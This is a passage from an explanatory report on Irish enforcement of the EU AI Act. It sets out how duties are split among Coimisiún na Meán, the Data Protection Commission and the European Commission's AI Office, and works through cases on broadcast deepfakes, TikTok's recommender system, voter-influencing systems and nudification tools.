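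The notes state government policy, but S.I. 405 of 2026 makes the legal assignment and prevails if the final wording differs from the General Scheme. In its summary of that instrument, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment does not specify which field any authority covers.

The government also gave Coimisiún na Meán "certain parts" of the prohibited practices without saying which, and used the same phrase for the Data Protection Commission. King and colleagues link the Data Protection Commission's share to biometrics and law enforcement. That would leave manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), as the natural share for a media regulator.

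| Area | Responsible authority | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 transparency duties for online platforms, audiovisual media and radio | Coimisiún na Meán | Stated by government |
| "Certain parts" of Article 5 in the same sectors | Coimisiún na Meán | Stated by government |
| Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people in those sectors | Coimisiún na Meán | Inferred |
| Tools for making sexual images without consent | Coimisiún na Meán or the Data Protection Commission | Inferred |
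| AI for recruiting and managing staff, including at a broadcaster | Workplace Relations Commission | Stated by government |
| Systems that influence voters | Data Protection Commission | Assigned by law |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | European Commission's AI Office | Assigned by law |

The General Scheme also leaves it unclear who would enforce Article 50 against companies that are neither platforms nor broadcasters. The government listed the article for Coimisiún na Meán and for no other authority. An independent Irish company that sells a chatbot to dentists, for example, must design it so that patients know they are dealing with a machine. Unless S.I. 405 settles the question, no national authority is clearly responsible for checking that the company does so.

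In its work programme, Coimisiún na Meán (2026) planned to set up its AI Act functions during the year and then run them within its existing regulatory work. This makes sense for broadcasters, which it already supervises, but an AI company with no other link to the media would be new to it.

### What the European Commission keeps for itself

The amended Article 75 of the AI Act reserves two groups of systems for the European Commission's AI Office: AI in very large platforms and search engines, and most AI that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose model. The Commission has designated seven of the nine platforms under the Online Safety Code as very large. Among platforms, that leaves AI on Tumblr, Udemy and smaller services outside the Code that could fall to Coimisiún na Meán. The rule on general-purpose models also excludes systems unrelated to social media, such as ChatGPT,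 because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its underlying model.

An Irish radio station that uses a platform company's tool still answers to an Irish authority, while the AI Office would deal with any fault in the tool itself.

Coimisiún na Meán can ask the AI Office to act on the reserved systems by sending a reasoned request through Ireland's single point of contact. Under the 2026 Act, it can also forward a complaint from the public directly to the AI Office. Section 76 lets it assign officers to joint investigations with the European Commission. With a warrant from the District Court, those officers can enter premises in Ireland and bring Commission officials with them. The regulator could therefore take part in a search of a platform's Dublin offices, but it would have no say over the outcome.

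A good argument for this arrangement is that a recommender system works in much the same way across the EU, and 27 national authorities could reach different conclusions about it. The disadvantage is that the AI Office must divide its attention among complaints from every member state.

### A deepfake in a television programme

Suppose an Irish television channel makes a documentary about a political scandal. It uses AI to show a former minister giving an interview that never took place, and the result looks like archive footage.

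As the deployer, the channel must clearly disclose under Article 50(4) that the footage is artificial, by the time viewers first see it.

The AI Act relaxes the channel's duty for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The channel must still disclose that the programme contains AI-generated or manipulated material, but it can do so in a way that does not spoil the viewer's enjoyment. For a comedy sketch, a caption at the start would probably be enough. The relaxed duty is less likely to cover the documentary, because viewers might reasonably take the interview for a real one. Someone who later sees a 20-second clip on social media would also miss a caption at the start. The machine-readable mark that the software's provider must add under Article 50(2) is more useful for such clips, if copying does not remove it.

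The position is less clear if the channel bought the finished programme from an independent producer. The producer used the AI system and is the deployer, so the channel could argue that Article 50(4) does not apply to the channel itself. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties, published on 20 July 2026, are not binding, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* points out. If the channel disputed that it was covered, a court would have to decide.

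Under the government's plan, Coimisiún na Meán is responsible for overseeing the channel. It could investigate and serve a contravention notice requiring the channel to label the repeat and the on-demand version. It could also apply its ordinary broadcasting rules on fairness and accuracy, which bind the channel regardless of who made the programme or whether anyone used AI.

Responsibility for supervising the software company is harder to establish. If the company built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises it. If it is an independent Irish firm using someone else's model, Coimisiún na Meán would have to argue that the company's duties arise "in respect of" audiovisual media. That argument is plausible for software designed for television studios, but less so for a general video generator that one studio happens to use.

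### A recommender system and children

On 3 July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wrote to Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, about TikTok. In ICCL's *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2025), Kris Shrishak said it had material indicating that TikTok's recommender systems significantly harmed children and triggered the prohibitions in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). The prohibitions had applied since February, but the government had not said which authority would enforce them, so ICCL had nowhere to send a complaint.

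Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They apply even if the company did not intend the distortion.

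Point (b) suits a complaint about children better because the complainant would not have to identify a manipulative technique. The harm would still be hard to prove. Keeping a 13-year-old awake for an extra hour probably would not qualify, but a feed might qualify if it detected a child's distress and responded with hundreds of videos about self-harm.

ICCL relied on an unredacted complaint from a group of cases that 14 US states had brought against TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. Such a complaint can reveal internal company research that outsiders rarely see. But it sets out one side's allegations, so a regulator would need to get the underlying records and test them.

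The government signed S.I. 366 three weeks after the letter, but the instrument made nobody responsible for manipulation on social media, so ICCL's problem remained. The General Scheme of February 2026 suggested that Coimisiún na Meán would have this responsibility. In July, the EU gave the European Commission sole responsibility for AI in very large platforms, including TikTok.

In July 2025, there was no route for ICCL's complaint. ICCL could now complain to Coimisiún na Meán or the AI Office of Ireland, and either could pass the complaint to the European Commission's AI Office, but the Irish authority that ICCL asked for would not decide the case. If the complaint were instead about Tumblr's recommender system, Coimisiún na Meán could investigate and, if the evidence were strong enough, serve a prohibition notice.

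Coimisiún na Meán can still use the Digital Services Act against TikTok, which has its EU base in Dublin. That law requires platforms open to children to protect children's privacy, safety and security, and to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The regulator can enforce those duties unless the Commission opens its own case. Because the regulator would not need to prove manipulation or significant harm, the Digital Services Act will often be easier to use than the AI Act, even against a small platform that it supervises under both laws.

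### A system built to influence voters

Point 8 of Annex III covers AI systems used to influence voters, but it excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes.

The law clearly gives enforcement for point 8 of Annex III to the Data Protection Commission. Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers the authorities for that point, as well as for AI in policing, border control and the courts. In S.I. 366, the minister designated the Data Protection Commission for the purposes of that paragraph. The minister's choice was limited because Article 74(8) requires either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, including independence.

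Coimisiún na Meán therefore has only its Article 77 role in deciding whether such a system meets the high-risk rules. This division could produce odd results. Suppose a broadcaster's website has an AI quiz that asks people their views and recommends a party. Voters see the output directly, so the only doubt is whether the broadcaster intends to influence their votes. The Data Protection Commission would have to decide this, even though Coimisiún na Meán knows far more about election coverage.

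Coimisiún na Meán may have a larger role if the system makes deepfakes. If a campaign group posts a fake video of a candidate withdrawing, Article 50 requires the group to disclose that the video is artificial. The government's wording could cover what the group publishes on an online platform, even though the group is not a platform. In an election before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, Coimisiún na Meán might have more to enforce under the AI Act than the Data Protection Commission.

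Coimisiún na Meán also has a newer power to supervise political advertising, under an EU regulation on its transparency and targeting. The regulator planned to set up this supervision in 2026. The regulation requires labels on political advertisements and restricts the use of personal data to target them. These rules apply equally to a campaign video made with AI and one filmed with actors.

### A tool that makes sexual images without consent

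The new Article 5 ban on "nudification" apps and tools for child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must not release AI systems without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, against such material. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore break the law even if it is not openly offered as a tool for undressing people.

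The AI Act, including its ban, does not apply to people who use these tools for personal purposes, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, but other Irish law does. The Law Society of Ireland reports that when Jeremy Godfrey called for stronger laws in February 2026, he also told the committee that non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were illegal in Ireland, and that platforms must remove such content when someone reports it.

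NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban began, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It was too early to judge the regulators, but the figure gives an idea of the work they face.

It is uncertain which Irish authority has to enforce the nudification ban. The government published the General Scheme before the EU adopted the ban, so the notes could not have assigned this task. A typical nudification site alters a photograph and returns it to the user who uploaded it. Because the site does not publish the result, it is probably not an online platform under the Digital Services Act and certainly not a broadcaster. The Data Protection Commission has a reasonable claim, since a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, but Coimisiún na Meán has more experience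 with this kind of harm. The government should name one of them if S.I. 405 does not.

Whichever authority is responsible will have some powers that suit anonymous websites. Under the 2026 Act, its officers can demand information about who owns a site and can obtain a product under a cover identity. Section 75 lets them order the operator to remove content that refers to the tool, or to display a warning, if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. If the operator does not comply, officers can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. The operator can appeal to the High Court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Restricting access is likely to be the most useful power against a site whose owner is outside the EU and ignores the authority.

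Early in 2026, users made sexual images of real people with Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X. Coimisiún na Meán responded with a statement stressing that the European Commission oversees the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act did not yet ban tools that make such images. Now that it does, Grok falls to the Commission's AI Office rather than Coimisiún na Meán. Both grounds in Article 75 apply, because Grok forms part of a very large platform and xAI also develops the underlying model.

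A single incident on X could still involve both regulators:

| Question | Rules | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Grok have adequate safeguards against making the image? | AI Act | European Commission's AI Office |
| Did X assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading? | Digital Services Act | European Commission |
| Did X respond properly when the victim reported the image? | Digital Services Act | Coimisiún na Meán, unless the European Commission opens a case |
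| Did X keep children from seeing pornography? | Online Safety Code | Coimisiún na Meán |

On the day the ban began, the Commission also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent sexualised AI deepfake apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

Coimisiún na Meán's most direct action against X in 2026 was its first formal investigation under its own Online Safety Code. It opened the investigation on 8 September over concerns that X's age checks might not work effectively (Coimisiún na Meán, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026). The investigation does not depend on whether anyone made the content with AI. If the regulator finds a breach, it can seek a fine of up to €20 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher.
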